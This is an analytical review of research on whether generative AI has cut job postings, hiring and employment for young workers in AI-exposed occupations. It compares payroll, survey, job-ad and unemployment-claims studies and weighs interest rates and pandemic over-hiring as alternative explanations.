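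Dodini and Smith argue that new entrants are likely to suffer most because fewer than half of firms' typical ads explicitly require more than two years of experience. That is a reasonable guess about who applies for these jobs, but they didn't compare junior and senior postings to see whether junior roles fell faster.

An average over all exposed occupations can hide a fall in one of them. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found in Lightcast data that junior vacancies for software developers fell 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. The decline was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering. Software is one part of the New York Fed's exposed group, so both results can be true.

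Westby and colleagues also found that experience requirements rose mainly because employers asked for more experience under the same job titles. This means the number of junior ads can fall while the total number of vacancies stays the same. If a company adds "three years' experience" to an ad that used to ask for none, the ad no longer counts as junior, and new graduates have one fewer job to apply for.

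In the World Bank's estimates, postings that didn't require an advanced degree fell by 18 percent and those that didn't require extensive experience by 20 percent, compared with 12 percent on average. AI-LERT points the other way, with falls at every level of experience:

| Experience required | Difference in vacancy growth per 10 points of exposure |
| --- | --- |
| Less than one year | −14% |
| One to two years | −19.4% |
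| Two to four years | −14.1% |
| More than four years | −16% |

The differences between these groups are not statistically significant. All four falls are larger than the overall 12.4 percent, so they cannot be parts of the same total. Le Fil IA dates them to the second quarter of 2026, a quarter earlier than the overall figure. Either the gap narrowed over the summer or the ads that state an experience requirement differ from the rest. The four falls are therefore not comparable with the 12.4 percent, although some news reports present them together.

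### From a relative fall to total postings

A gap between occupations doesn't show how many postings AI removed overall. Dodini and Smith estimate that exposure reduced total postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. They don't print the calculation, but their figures fit a simple version of it:

total loss = sum over occupations of (share of postings × score × loss per point)

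At a loss of 0.8 percent per point, an average score of 3.25 points implies a loss of 0.8 × 3.25 = 2.6 percent. That is near the mean of about 4 implied by the results for firms. The calculation assumes that AI had no effect on occupations that score zero. If employers spent the money they saved on other staff, the true loss is smaller, and if AI also made them cautious about hiring in general, it is larger. The regression can't show which happened because it measures only differences between occupations.

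Even if the 2.6 percent figure is right, it contradicts the New York Fed less than the headlines suggest. Audoly, Guerin and Topa accept that AI may be contributing to recent developments and deny only that it is the main driver of the slowdown. A 2.6 percent loss could be a small part of that slowdown.

In a third study, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board examined whether firms and industries that adopt AI then advertise fewer jobs in total. They measured industries' adoption with a census survey of AI use, and each firm's adoption by the share of its earlier ads in which it asked for AI or machine-learning skills. They found no sign of a reduction in postings between September 2023 and November 2025.

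At least one version of their industry test is too imprecise to rule out the Dallas Fed's figure. When they related postings to AI use six months earlier, the coefficient was −0.032, with a standard error of 0.189. For an industry with 10 percentage points more AI use, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 percent fewer postings to 3 percent more. The estimates with other lags were positive and allow for a smaller decline at most.

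The results for firms are far more precise, since they cover about a million companies, but they measure AI adoption rather than exposure. Across all firms, only 1.6 percent of ads asked for AI skills, and Liu and Webber calculate that this was associated with at most 0.13 percent more postings. Dodini and Smith would count a highly exposed call centre as exposed even if it never advertised for AI skills, but Liu and Webber would count it as a firm that hasn't adopted AI. The Board's data start in September 2023, so their starting level already reflects any fall in postings in the first nine months after ChatGPT's release.

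Liu and Webber acknowledge that there could be losses in some occupations if firms moved their postings to other kinds of work. Ahn and Carollo (2026), also at the Board, looked directly at exposed workers in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They took official vacancy counts by industry and used Lightcast to divide them among occupations. If an industry has 1,000 official vacancies and 30 percent of its Lightcast ads are for developers, they assign 300 vacancies to developers. This ties the totals to government figures, although the mix within each industry still depends on online ads.

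They then calculated market tightness, which compares vacancies with the number of people looking for work. Since 2023, tightness has stayed below its pre-pandemic level for workers in occupations with high exposure on the 2023 scores and high demand for AI skills, while it has largely recovered for workers with low exposure. This supports a relative weakening of demand, but because the comparison starts before the pandemic, it can't show whether ChatGPT triggered the weakening. By mid-2026, Ahn and Carollo saw signs of improvement for the exposed group.

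## Young workers in payroll and hiring records

Unlike job ads, payroll records show who is employed, and often how old they are, so researchers can use them to check whether AI affects beginners first. The best-known study of this kind, from Stanford University, reported in November 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to the least exposed. In August 2026 it reported a gap of 19 percent. The two figures were calculated differently, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the gap grew.

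### The payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers under 70 at firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021, of whom 250,000 to 350,000 were aged 22 to 25. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the official monthly household survey, reaches about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular kinds of job.

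ADP gives each of its roughly 7,000 job titles a SOC code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these codes to the GPT-4-rated beta and sorted occupations into exposure quintiles. They then tracked employment in each quintile for six age groups.

Comparing age groups helps narrow down the causes. A slump in demand for software should hurt a 45-year-old developer as well as a 23-year-old, so a fall among the young alone needs another explanation, which needn't be AI. A firm that wants to shrink often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, and a hiring freeze is hardest on people looking for a first job. Exposed jobs also more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, but the researchers see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

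### From 16 to 19 percent

The 16 percent comes from a regression that compares quintiles within the same firm. In simplified form:

log of expected employment = a constant for each firm and quintile + a constant for each firm and month + the gap between quintiles in that month

If a firm cuts every group by a fifth, the constant for that firm and month absorbs the cut, so only differences between groups at the same firm count towards the gap. This removes shocks that affect whole firms, but not a shock to one occupation, such as a correction after firms hired too many developers.

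The regression estimated a fall of 15 log points for the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, or about 14 percent (1 − e^(−0.15)). The 16 percent figure is the same gap measured as the least exposed group's gain relative to the most exposed, about e^(0.15) − 1.

The August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), extends the data to June 2026 and leads with a simpler measure that has no controls. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grown about 10 percent in the other three:

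shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

By this measure, the gap had widened to 15 percent by July 2025. The within-firm estimate became less certain. The revision also improved the matching of occupation codes and filled in many missing ones. The table shows how the regression for ages 22 to 25 changed.

| Data up to | Firms included | Fourth quintile | Fifth (most exposed) quintile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
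| July 2025 | Strict size filter | −10.5 log points | −11.7 log points |
| June 2026 | Strict size filter | −12.8 log points | −5.3 log points (not significant) |
| June 2026 | Minimal filter | −11.3 log points | −6.8 log points |

The most exposed quintile now shows a smaller fall than the fourth, which doesn't fit the expectation that more exposure means fewer jobs. Beta is unreliable at ranking different kinds of office work, so the order of the top two quintiles may not mean much. But the 19 percent figure includes shocks to whole firms, and the estimate designed to remove them has roughly halved for the most exposed group.

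### Automating and assisting uses

The Stanford team also used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate work that AI takes over (automation) from work that it helps with (augmentation). For each occupation, they calculated the share of related Claude conversations in each category. Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the highest automation shares, but there was no similar pattern for augmentation.

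A single regression then included the automation share, the augmentation share and total Claude use. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the automation share. The difference was 3.6 points for ages 26 to 30 and less than one point for workers over 40. For augmentation, the estimate for the youngest group was slightly positive with the March 2025 usage data and slightly negative with later releases, and neither was distinguishable from zero. For workers aged 41 to 49, higher augmentation was associated with employment growth that was 2.4 points higher.

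This is probably the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would particularly affect young workers in jobs where people hand whole tasks to Claude. But the usage records start in late 2024, after much of the decline, so here too heavy use of Claude could be a result of weak hiring rather than its cause. The groups with the lowest augmentation also hardly use Claude, so that comparison is partly between jobs that use AI and jobs that don't, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues report similar results after dropping occupations with little use.

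Pay has changed much less than employment. Base pay followed similar trends across age groups and exposure quintiles, but the ADP measure leaves out bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Technology firms, remote work and education

Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the Stanford diagnosis flawed, and much of the debate is about what other change could have produced the same pattern. The revision tests several alternative explanations by adding one control at a time. The estimates compare employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed quintiles.

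| Control added | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
| Share of postings that offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and college share | −8.0 (not significant) |

The technology slump doesn't explain the gap. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and excluding firms in information and computer systems design shrinks it only slightly.

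The researchers also split occupations by whether people can do them from home. Young workers in more exposed jobs did worse in both groups. The result for jobs that can't be done remotely is more informative, because working from home can't directly explain a decline among bank tellers or receptionists. But exposure and remote work overlap so much that only two remote-capable occupations fall in the least exposed quintile, so the researchers had to merge quintiles to make the comparison. Lambert and Schindler, using different data, give remote work a much larger role.

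Of the controls, education changes the estimate most. Including it halves the estimate, and in the sample of firms that starts in 2021 it cuts the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is no longer significant. Whether to include it depends on what differences in education reflect. If graduates who studied during the pandemic learned less, employers might avoid them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller estimate is the better one. But if language models are good at what colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

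A bigger worry is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' job growth between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey (ACS), a large official survey. The ACS estimate's confidence interval includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health care and public administration, the most exposed jobs for young people grew 25 points faster than the least exposed in the ACS but 7 points slower in the ADP data.

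These sectors employ 24 percent of young workers in the ACS sample but only 16 percent in ADP's. Some graduates who would once have joined a bank may now work for a hospital or city government that ADP doesn't cover. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but counting respondents without weights raises the ACS gap only to 4.7 points. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country.

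In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results descriptive, not causal, and acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had followed different paths before ChatGPT.

### Hires

In the ADP data, the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs came from differences in hiring, not from more workers leaving exposed jobs. Separations fell in both the most and the least exposed quintiles, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile.

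The US Census Bureau has better coverage of hires because its records come from the wage reports that employers file with the states. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that these records include a worker's industry but not occupation, so Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, had to measure exposure for each industry in each state. By this measure, a cleaner at a software company counts as more exposed than a programmer at a supermarket chain.

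Hires of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industry-state groups dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Over the next ten quarters, young workers' employment there fell by 12 percent, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most sectors show this pattern. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment, but *You're (not) Hired* finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hires.

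The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, mostly because the workforce had shrunk. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 500 a year. If hires fall to 440 and employment eventually settles at 880, the hiring rate returns to 50 percent, even though the industry hires 60 fewer young people each year.

In the paper that introduced observed exposure, Anthropic used the CPS, which interviews the same people in consecutive months, to count how many 22- to 25-year-olds reported a new job each month in occupations with high or zero exposure. About 2 percent a month started a job with zero exposure, and this rate held steady. The rate for highly exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, job starts in exposed occupations were 14 percent lower than in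 2022. There was no similar decline among workers over 25.

The 14 percent figure is only just statistically significant, and people sometimes misreport job changes in surveys. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart on 8 March because the labels of the exposed and unexposed groups had been swapped, which made the original appear to show the opposite result. The corrected version agrees with the payroll and Census data on the direction of the change but not on its timing. Tucker found an immediate drop, while the lines in Anthropic's chart separate about a year later. A small survey can easily miss the start of a decline, so the results don't contradict each other, but the chart doesn't help to date the effect.

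### Firms that recruit people to install AI

An occupational exposure score is the same for a programmer at a firm that uses AI tools heavily and one at a firm that bans them. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, instead looked for firms that had adopted generative AI. They used LinkedIn profiles and job ads from the data company Revelio Labs, in a version updated in May 2026.

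The researchers first searched 198.8 million job ads for terms such as "LLM" and "prompt engineering", which narrowed the set to 603,152. They then used a language model to pick out 131,845 ads for "integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into a firm's work. Any firm with at least one such ad counts as an adopter. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7 percent of the firms in the sample but had about 16 percent of its jobs.

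Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI began to fall relative to other firms in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. "Junior" refers to job level, not age. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter also gives a fall of about 9 percent, so a general slump at adopting firms can't be the cause. As in the ADP data, the fall came from slower hiring, and separations also declined.

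The timing makes it harder to attribute the decline in junior hiring to AI adoption. Before 2023 only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator ad, so roughly one in twenty of the eventual adopters had done so when the decline began. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. Alternatively, large firms with many technical staff may have cut junior hiring for other reasons and brought in AI later. Adopters average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and are almost four times as likely to be in the information sector.

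A second test lines up firms by the date of their first integrator ad. Junior employment at these firms follows that of non-adopters for the eight quarters before the ad, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This is much better evidence for an effect of adoption, but it is a little hard to reconcile with the first result. If firms that adopted in late 2024 had already cut junior jobs in early 2023, the fall should appear before their adoption date. Perhaps early adopters account for most of the early decline.

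The study also provides evidence on whether employers rewrite jobs, which Wang and colleagues could only infer from averages. Within the same firm and occupation, exposed tasks became rarer in adopters' junior ads after ChatGPT's release, but not in their senior ads. For each one-standard-deviation increase in a task's exposure, the decline was about 4 percentage points larger at adopters than at other firms. The estimate for juniors alone is only marginally significant and covers 923 firms.

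The study's comparison group includes firms that use AI heavily but never advertised for an integrator, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

### Europe and Canada

The American pattern also appears in Europe, at least in similar data. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, applies a version of the Stanford design to Revelio records of large firms in the United States and the European Union. After controlling for shocks to each firm, it finds relative declines of similar size among early-career workers in exposed jobs. But its exposure score draws on the tone of news coverage, and an occupation may get negative coverage because employers have stopped hiring for it.

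Bagnoli and colleagues also cite a British study by Klein Teeselink, which found that employment fell mainly in junior positions and that reduced hiring drove the fall. In Finland, however, population records they cite show only small differences in employment and pay between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

Statistics Canada also did not see AI as the main reason for the country's weak youth hiring, as the headline of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* indicates. Hiring of young Canadians fell even in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a Head Topics report on the study. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a related argument about the United States, where unemployment has risen both for graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed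 jobs.

A fall in youth hiring across both exposed jobs and the rest is good evidence that the market for beginners is weak in general. The Canadian result therefore contradicts the claim that AI explains most of the fall. It is still compatible with a smaller, additional effect of AI on exposed jobs, which would show up only as a modest gap between those jobs and the rest.

### Why employment, hires and postings can differ

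Employment is a stock, and hires and separations are the flows that change it:

employment at the end of the year = employment at the start + hires − separations

For an age group, birthdays also move people in and out, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in that.

In the ADP data, both hiring and separations have fallen since 2022, so employment alone understates how much harder it has become to get hired. Suppose a firm has 1,000 young workers, hires 400 a year and loses 400. If it cuts hiring by 10 percent, to 360, and 400 people still leave, employment falls by only 4 percent, to 960. If 40 fewer people quit because the job market is poor, employment stays at 1,000 and a payroll study finds no change, although young applicants have 40 fewer openings.

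Job postings measure youth hiring less directly than payroll records do. Most ads don't specify an age, and many are open to both new graduates and people with a few years' experience. If employers start choosing the more experienced applicants, youth hiring falls while the ads stay the same. The New York Fed's finding that junior postings had no trend relative to senior ones is therefore compatible with the payroll results. Firms may also fill jobs through referrals or internships without advertising.

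A hiring slowdown may also not show up in unemployment figures. The CPS records the previous occupation of people who have lost a job, but a new college graduate has no previous occupation to record. Anthropic found no rise in unemployment among young people in exposed occupations, and noted that those who aren't hired may stay in their current job, take a different one or go back to school.

### From a relative fall to total jobs

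The Stanford revision found no widespread displacement. Total employment in its sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile. These figures somewhat overstate growth because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

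The fall is also much smaller for young people as a whole. The two most exposed quintiles had 57 percent of the age group's jobs in November 2022:

change in young employment = 0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% = −2%

Most of the jobs lost in exposed occupations were offset by growth elsewhere. A gap of this size can arise even if no jobs are lost overall. If 57 of 100 young workers have exposed jobs and six of them move to less exposed ones, exposed employment falls from 57 to 51 and other employment rises from 43 to 49. The gap is 1 − (51/57) / (49/43), or 21 percent, though all 100 people still have work. Some may have worse jobs, but a graduate who waits tables instead of writing software still counts as employed.

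As with postings, the gap also can't show any effect AI has on both groups equally, a limitation Hosseini and Lichtinger call the "missing intercept problem". The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) weighs the jobs AI replaces against the extra demand for labour that higher productivity can create. It concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

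## Whether exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

Studies that use ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a dividing line rely on the parallel trends assumption, which is hard to defend if exposed jobs were already weakening. The New York Fed found an earlier decline in job postings, and Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found signs of earlier deterioration in unemployment claims and graduates' careers. They call the release a "faulty natural experiment" because other factors were already affecting the same jobs.

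### Unemployment claims by occupation group

Every month, state unemployment offices report how many people receive benefits and which occupation group they last worked in. Frank and colleagues used the reports from January 2015 to October 2025 to calculate unemployment risk, the share of a group's workers who receive benefits, as in Frank's earlier study with Ahn and Moro. The calculation multiplies the number of claimants by four because the reports cover only one week per month. This overstates the risk, because most people who claim in one week also claim in the next. With 20 claimants and 980 people at work, the true share is 2 percent, but the calculation gives 80 / (80 + 980), or 7.5 percent. Comparisons over time are less distorted, since the same error affects every month.

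The reports divide occupations into only 22 broad groups, so each group needs a single exposure score. Frank and colleagues use the plain average of the 2023 beta scores for the detailed occupations in each group. Construction and extraction has the lowest score, at 0.069, and computer and mathematical work has the highest, at 0.741.

These averages hide large differences within groups. The group for arts, entertainment, sports and media scores 0.471, though it includes athletes at 0 and dancers at 0.036. A plain average also gives a rare occupation as much weight as a common one. If a group has two occupations, one with 10,000 workers and a score of 0.8 and the other with 90,000 workers and a score of 0.2, the group scores 0.5 while the average worker scores 0.26. A rise in claims among the 90,000 would then look like a rise among moderately exposed workers. The analysis also doesn't separate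 claimants by age, and new graduates often can't claim benefits, so it largely misses the people for whom payroll records show the biggest fall.

Workers in exposed groups normally face a much lower risk of unemployment than others. The gap widened during the pandemic, when many of them could work from home, and narrowed sharply from early 2022. Risk in the most exposed groups was lowest in early 2022, rose over the following months and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. The table shows average risk in five of the groups.

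| Occupation group | Exposure score | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Office and administrative | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Business and financial | 0.52 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Production | 0.13 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Construction and extraction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

From 2022 to 2023–25, risk rose by 87 percent in computing and 5 percent in construction. It rose by at least 22 percent in each of the ten most exposed groups, but the increases only loosely followed exposure. Risk rose more in production (27 percent) than in office work (22 percent), which is more exposed.

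Overall risk since ChatGPT's release is comparable to its level before the pandemic, as Frank and colleagues say, but the relative positions of occupational groups have changed. Compared with 2015–19, risk is about 19 percent higher in computing and 25 percent lower in construction. Exposed groups seem to have lost more than they gained during the pandemic.

Frank and colleagues also used a program to find when risk shifted. It splits each series into periods of at least 12 months with different average levels. All five exposure quintiles have breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. These breaks are weaker evidence of an early decline than they appear. They are exactly 12 months apart, the shortest gap the program allows, so that rule may have determined the 2022 date. The least exposed quintile also has the 2022 break, so it isn't specific to exposed work.

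Only the three most exposed quintiles have another break, between April and June 2023. Frank and colleagues discount it because risk then flattened or fell. But the program detects changes in level, and average risk in the exposed groups was higher in 2023–25 than in 2022, so this break probably marks a rise in risk. The 12-month rule could have delayed the date of this break too.

Technology workers in California have little weight in these figures. The national series give every state equal weight, and California reported no computing claimants in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020. California, Washington and Alaska are among the few states where risk in computing rose after ChatGPT's release. Excluding California doesn't change the national timing, but that doesn't show what happened to the workers missing from its reports.

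### Interest rates or ChatGPT

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to hire ahead of future growth, which many technology companies had been doing. To see whether rates could explain the claims, Frank and colleagues estimated a regression that, in simplified form, is:

log of risk = constants for state and calendar month + a × rate + b × exposure + c × (exposure × rate)

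"Rate" is the federal funds rate, the Fed's main policy rate, in percent, and the logarithm has base 10. The last term is an interaction, which lets the difference between exposed and unexposed groups change with the rate. The estimates are −0.467 for *b* and 0.075 for *c*:

- at a rate of 0, the difference is −0.467, and 10^(−0.467) = 0.34, so a fully exposed group has 66 percent lower risk than an unexposed one
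- at a rate of 5 percent, it is −0.467 + 5 × 0.075 = −0.092, and 10^(−0.092) = 0.81, so its risk is only 19 percent lower

No group scores 0 or 1. The same estimates give 51 and 13 percent for the gap between construction and computing. Higher rates could therefore explain most of the lost advantage even if AI had no effect.

Frank and colleagues then added an indicator for the months from December 2022 onward and let it interact with exposure as well.

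| Interactions with exposure | Exposure × rate | Exposure × ChatGPT period | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate only | 0.075 | – | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT period only | – | 0.261 | 39.5% |
| Both | 0.119 | −0.110 (not significant) | 39.9% |

If the rate interaction is left out, risk in a fully exposed group appears to rise by 82 percent relative to an unexposed one after ChatGPT's release (10^0.261 = 1.82). This effect disappears when the interaction is included, and the terms for exposure after ChatGPT then add less than 0.001 to the share of variation explained (R²).

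This is good evidence that the large estimate is unreliable, but it doesn't establish that interest rates caused the decline. The federal funds rate exceeded 3 percent in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so a regression can barely separate the effect of high rates from the effect of ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this problem and make it their main argument, because it affects any study that uses November 2022 as its starting point.

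R² is also a poor guide here. The model with only the ChatGPT interaction explains almost as much as the full one. Lasting differences between occupation groups matter far more, and adding a constant for each group raises the explained share to 56 percent. A sizeable effect of AI after 2022 could therefore add very little to R². The full model also has a term combining exposure, interest rate and ChatGPT's release, so the −0.110 coefficient describes the period after the release at an interest rate of zero, which never occurred. It therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT protected exposed workers.

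Falling interest rates offer a better test. The rate-only estimates put risk in a fully exposed group 19 percent below that of an unexposed group when rates are at 5 percent, and 32 percent below when they are at 4 percent. Exposed groups should therefore regain some of their advantage as the Fed cuts if rates are the cause, but not if AI is.

### Graduates from 2021 onward

For graduates, Frank and colleagues started with 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles from Revelio Labs. They compared each class's share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all new jobs:

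job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 accounts for 20 percent of all job starts in a month but 17 percent of starts in exposed jobs, its gap is −15 percent.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 all followed nearly the same pattern, taking more than their share of exposed jobs for about four months after graduation and losing that lead by the sixth month. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse than earlier classes at getting exposed jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release, and the release changed little. They also fell short in better-paid jobs, though not in the least exposed jobs, so the problem wasn't specific to work that AI can do.

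The interest-rate explanation also fits the class of 2021 poorly. Those graduates fell behind in their first few months on the job market, in the summer of 2021, well before the Fed raised rates. They may have been competing with people who had graduated into the lockdowns of 2020, or newer graduates' profiles may be less complete.

The study finds that graduates took longer to find exposed jobs than unexposed ones after ChatGPT's release, but this result depends at least partly on how long each class is observed. Through the class of 2022, graduates whose first job was fully exposed found it up to a month sooner than classmates with unexposed jobs. In the classes of 2023 and 2024, they took about half a month longer. The data end in December 2024, so Frank and colleagues have less time to observe the later classes. When they count only jobs that start within 12 months of graduation, the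 class of 2023 also finds exposed jobs faster.

Pay fits an AI effect better, since the salary premium for exposed first jobs shrank by about 70 percent after ChatGPT's release, though Revelio estimates these salaries with a model. Graduates whose courses had covered more exposed tasks found work at most a few days faster after the release. Frank and colleagues see this as a sign that such skills kept their value. The course descriptions date from 2017 or earlier, so they can't show whether teaching students to use AI helps.

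### Falling postings and pandemic over-hiring

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) use 238 million Lightcast postings to argue that interest rates explain the weakening in exposed jobs. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but they used the same exposure scores as the Stanford study. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began to raise rates. About 38 percent of workers in these occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more steeply in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

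They also doubt that firms could have replaced staff so quickly. Almost half of the total decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, which offered the data protection that large companies need, didn't launch until that August. In a census survey from late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses planned to use AI in the following six months.

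Their explanation for the fall among young workers is partly arithmetic. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

The same arithmetic can make a single cut in hiring look like a problem that keeps getting worse. Suppose 100 people a year enter an occupation at 22 and employers permanently cut that number to 80. If nobody leaves, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds falls from 400 to 380 after one year, then to 360, 340 and finally 320, where it stays.

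Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford argue that if exposed jobs were only losing their pandemic gains, the gap among young workers should have stopped growing in late 2022, when it had returned to its 2018–19 level. Instead, it kept growing until mid-2026. But a one-off cut in hiring in 2022 could keep widening the gap for up to four years, which weakens their argument. The adjustment would probably be faster in practice, because workers enter at different ages and change jobs often. If the gap is still growing in 2027, a one-off cut in 2022 would be a hard way to explain it.

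The size of the fall is a better argument that pandemic over-hiring isn't the whole explanation. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. A return to the 2018–19 level would explain about 13 of those points, and over-hiring could explain the other 17 only if firms later cut back too far.

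A tax change may also explain part of the decline. From 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code required companies to spread the cost of research, including software developers' salaries, over five years. A company that earned $10 million and spent all of it on developers used to have no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most $2 million in the first year and owed tax on at least $8 million. Frank and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. The tax change can't explain much of the decline outside software, and excluding computer occupations hardly changes the Stanford results.

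Both sides cite a 2020 study of interest rates by Zens, Böck and Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet use it to argue that workers with easily automated tasks suffer more when rates rise. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use its data to show that occupations with high AI exposure are, on average, less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

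Both claims can be true, because jobs that older technology could automate aren't the same as jobs exposed to language models. But the 2020 study measured the effects of earlier interest rate changes, which mostly hit industries that produce goods. Its results may therefore not reflect how the 2022 increases affected software and finance. The Stanford team's control for interest rates has the same weakness.

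### November 2022 as a dividing date

*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of the returns to education and experience, uses the date of ChatGPT's release because it was a specific public release and rapid adoption followed. The study cites evidence that generative AI spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, and that at work it spread about as fast as the personal computer. It also allows the effect to vary by year after the release.

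Frank and colleagues reply that the technology improved gradually, even though ChatGPT's release suddenly changed public awareness. They cite estimates that the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three months since 2024. On this view, the effect on jobs should start small and grow, with no visible break in November 2022. Liberty Street Economics likewise expects only that a lasting gap would emerge "at some point" after the release.

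AI's gradual progress is a fair objection to studies that look for a sudden drop, but it doesn't explain a decline in early 2022. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, didn't become publicly available until June of that year, and it can't have affected office clerks or lawyers.

Employers could also have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. If so, postings should have fallen before firms used the tools, and fallen most at firms that later adopted them. But few employers can have expected ChatGPT in early 2022. Frank and colleagues add that if expectations were the cause, risk should have kept rising after the release. They also cite an experiment by Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

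Sweden allows a more direct comparison of the two dates. Its central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, gave each event its own term in a regression on 4.6 million job ads:

log of postings = constants for occupation and month + b₁ × (highly exposed, from April 2022) + b₂ × (highly exposed, from December 2022)

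Postings for highly exposed occupations fell by about 12 percent relative to others after the rate rise. A further 6 percent fall after ChatGPT's release wasn't statistically significant. This suggests the decline began before ChatGPT, but the result depends on the exposure score. With the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues, more of the decline comes after ChatGPT's release. The estimates also rely on each event having an immediate effect. If higher rates take a year to reduce hiring, the estimate for ChatGPT includes part of their effect.

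### Room for a later effect

An early decline doesn't rule out a second one caused by AI. That decline should continue after the effect of higher interest rates fades, and it should be largest where firms use AI to take over tasks. In the American job ads that Wang and colleagues scored, hiring began to shift away from exposed work only in the third quarter of 2023.

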